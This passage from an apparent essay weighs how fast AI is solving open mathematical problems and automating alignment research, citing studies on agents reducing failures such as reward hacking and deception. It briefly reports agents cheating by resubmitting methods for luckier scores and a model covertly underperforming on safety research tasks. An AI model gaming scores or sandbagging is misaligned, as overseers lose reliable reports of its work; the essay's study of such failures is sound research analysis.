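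AI's first apparent success came on Christmas morning in 2025, when two young enthusiasts posted an AI proof of one problem. A few hours later, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Ten days later the two had an AI solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier one. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run its AI on 700 problems marked as open. The AI solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so part of the apparent progress was a correction to the list of open problems.

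In May a separate DeepMind team reported that, in a single project, its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars each. At a half-life of 117 years, solving that share would take more than four years. The comparison is rough, because many Erdős problems are much less famous than the conjectures in Bergal's data and may be easier.

A single sweep also doesn't prove that the hazard rate has risen permanently. The agent failed on the other 344 problems, and running it again would probably solve few of them. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, that current models were good at searching long lists for easy problems, and that their successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures." But developers have been releasing better models every few months, and each new one can search the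 same list again.

AI has since solved problems that nobody would call easy.

| Problem | Posed | Solved with AI | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an optimization method by Yurii Nesterov always settles on the best answer | 1983 | October 2025 | 42 |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about evenly spaced points on a plane | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 |
| The Jacobian conjecture, about when certain functions also work in reverse | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 |
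| The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 |

The amount of human help varied. Ernest Ryu, who settled Nesterov's question using ChatGPT, spent about twelve hours over three days on a simplified version, checking each attempt and feeding the correct parts back. For the unit distance conjecture, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that Anthropic's model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on a 1998 list of 18 especially hard problems for the 21st century.

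Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

At the start of 2026, Bergal's hazard rate and Laplace's rule (1/168) would each have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being solved that year. One unlikely event can happen by luck, and these four problems are on the list because AI solved them. But at 0.6% a year, even all 206 of Sempere's conjectures together should produce only about one solution a year, and AI settled three very famous ones in about six months. In December 2024, the median surveyed researcher expected a result of this kind in about 2054.

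These results show that the hazard rate has risen, but not by how much. A tenfold rise would shorten the half-life from 117 years to 11.7 and increase the chance of a solution within five years from 3% to about 26%. A hundredfold rise would increase that chance to 95%. The multiplier now matters much more than whether the old half-life was 69 years or 117, and there is little historical evidence for choosing one.

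### AI agents working on safety problems

AI will help with safety problems as much as with mathematical ones only if it can do safety research as well as it does mathematics. The best direct test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the main experiments, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, one at a time.

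Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents shared their scores and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. Methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions did not count.

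The table shows how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (getting harmful help by disguising the request) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
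| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% |

The agents made progress on all ten, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark they had never seen and to larger models. But hallucination and concealing uncertainty, the two failures closest to the test case, were among the four that improved least. The hallucination tests also checked only for claims that a supplied document did not support, which is easier than checking whether a claim is true. Closing 40% of the gap leaves about 60% of the errors, so it is slightly less than one halving. Meeting the example criteria for the four-to-five-year claim would take between five and six halvings from the best rate on AA-Omniscience.

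Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after an average of about six hours. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. However, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

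The experiments have other limits. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the best methods, though never by enough to fail the check. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Why cheap checking matters

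A computer can check results on these ten failures, as it can check mathematical proofs, so researchers lose little time on bad ideas. Much of safety research has no such check. For example, nobody can quickly test whether a method for controlling today's models will still work on much more capable ones.

Suppose agents propose 100 fixes, of which five work. A perfect check finds all five. A judge who is right about each fix 60% of the time will approve three of the good ones but also 38 of the 95 bad ones, so only 7% of the approved fixes work. At 77% accuracy, the share is only 15%. Producing more ideas doesn't help much when someone must run expensive tests on dozens of approved fixes to find the few that work.

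These accuracy figures come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of how well AI models judge safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals for safety experiments, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and one proposal scored much higher than the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

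In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Models had improved greatly at mathematics since August, but there was no sign of similar progress on this test.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, especially as it was the highest of many scores, and the below-chance result may be bad luck. The test also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, not whether the proposed experiments would succeed, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. Even so, letting models choose a laboratory's safety research on this evidence would be risky.

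*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes giving agents the tasks that have a numerical score, such as resistance to jailbreaks, and leaving people to decide which scores are worth improving. The post adds that AI companies are already automating scored tasks in capabilities research, so safety needs more benchmarks to keep up. The models' own behavior may also be an obstacle. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the requirements in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with 16% in matched capabilities tasks.

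### The case for a larger speed-up

There are good reasons to expect AI to speed up safety research more than the TASTE results suggest. Agents have already done well on a less routine problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents closed 97% of the gap between a model trained this way and one trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of combined research and about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the shortage of human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment research. Cheap agents would relieve that shortage, but the problem these agents worked on also came with a numerical score.

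Agents may also be able to improve models more capable than themselves. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model had closed 65% of the gap on a combined test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Getting this close to Anthropic's own result in less than three days is impressive, though the company had already worked out what to measure.

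AI may be better at designing experiments than at judging proposals. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight open-ended research tasks in AI development, with another AI agent writing the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. On this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores showed no acceleration. The speed-up in research could therefore be very large or fairly ordinary, depending on which measure is more relevant.

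Agents could also make more research checkable. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that they could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating AI, including ways to see inside models and to supervise work that is hard to judge. If that succeeded, tasks that now depend on human opinion would have a reliable test. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an intern-level research assistant, and it and its competitors will soon have many more agents to try this with.

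Hallucination is one of the safety problems most likely to benefit, because a computer can score the answers to many factual questions. Harder cases, such as a subtle mistake in a long legal document, still need an expert. Chen and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with failures that may appear only when an agent has worked for days. Each experiment on such failures takes much longer than 30 minutes, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

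A slow part of the work can cancel much of the benefit of speeding up the rest. Suppose agents do half of the work ten times faster, but the other half takes as long as before. The whole project then takes 55% of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

For the problem with a five-year half-life and a 30% chance of never being solved, this would raise the five-year chance of a solution from 35% to 50%. If agents did all of the work ten times faster, the chance would be almost 70%. It could exceed 70% only if AI also found solutions that people would never have found.
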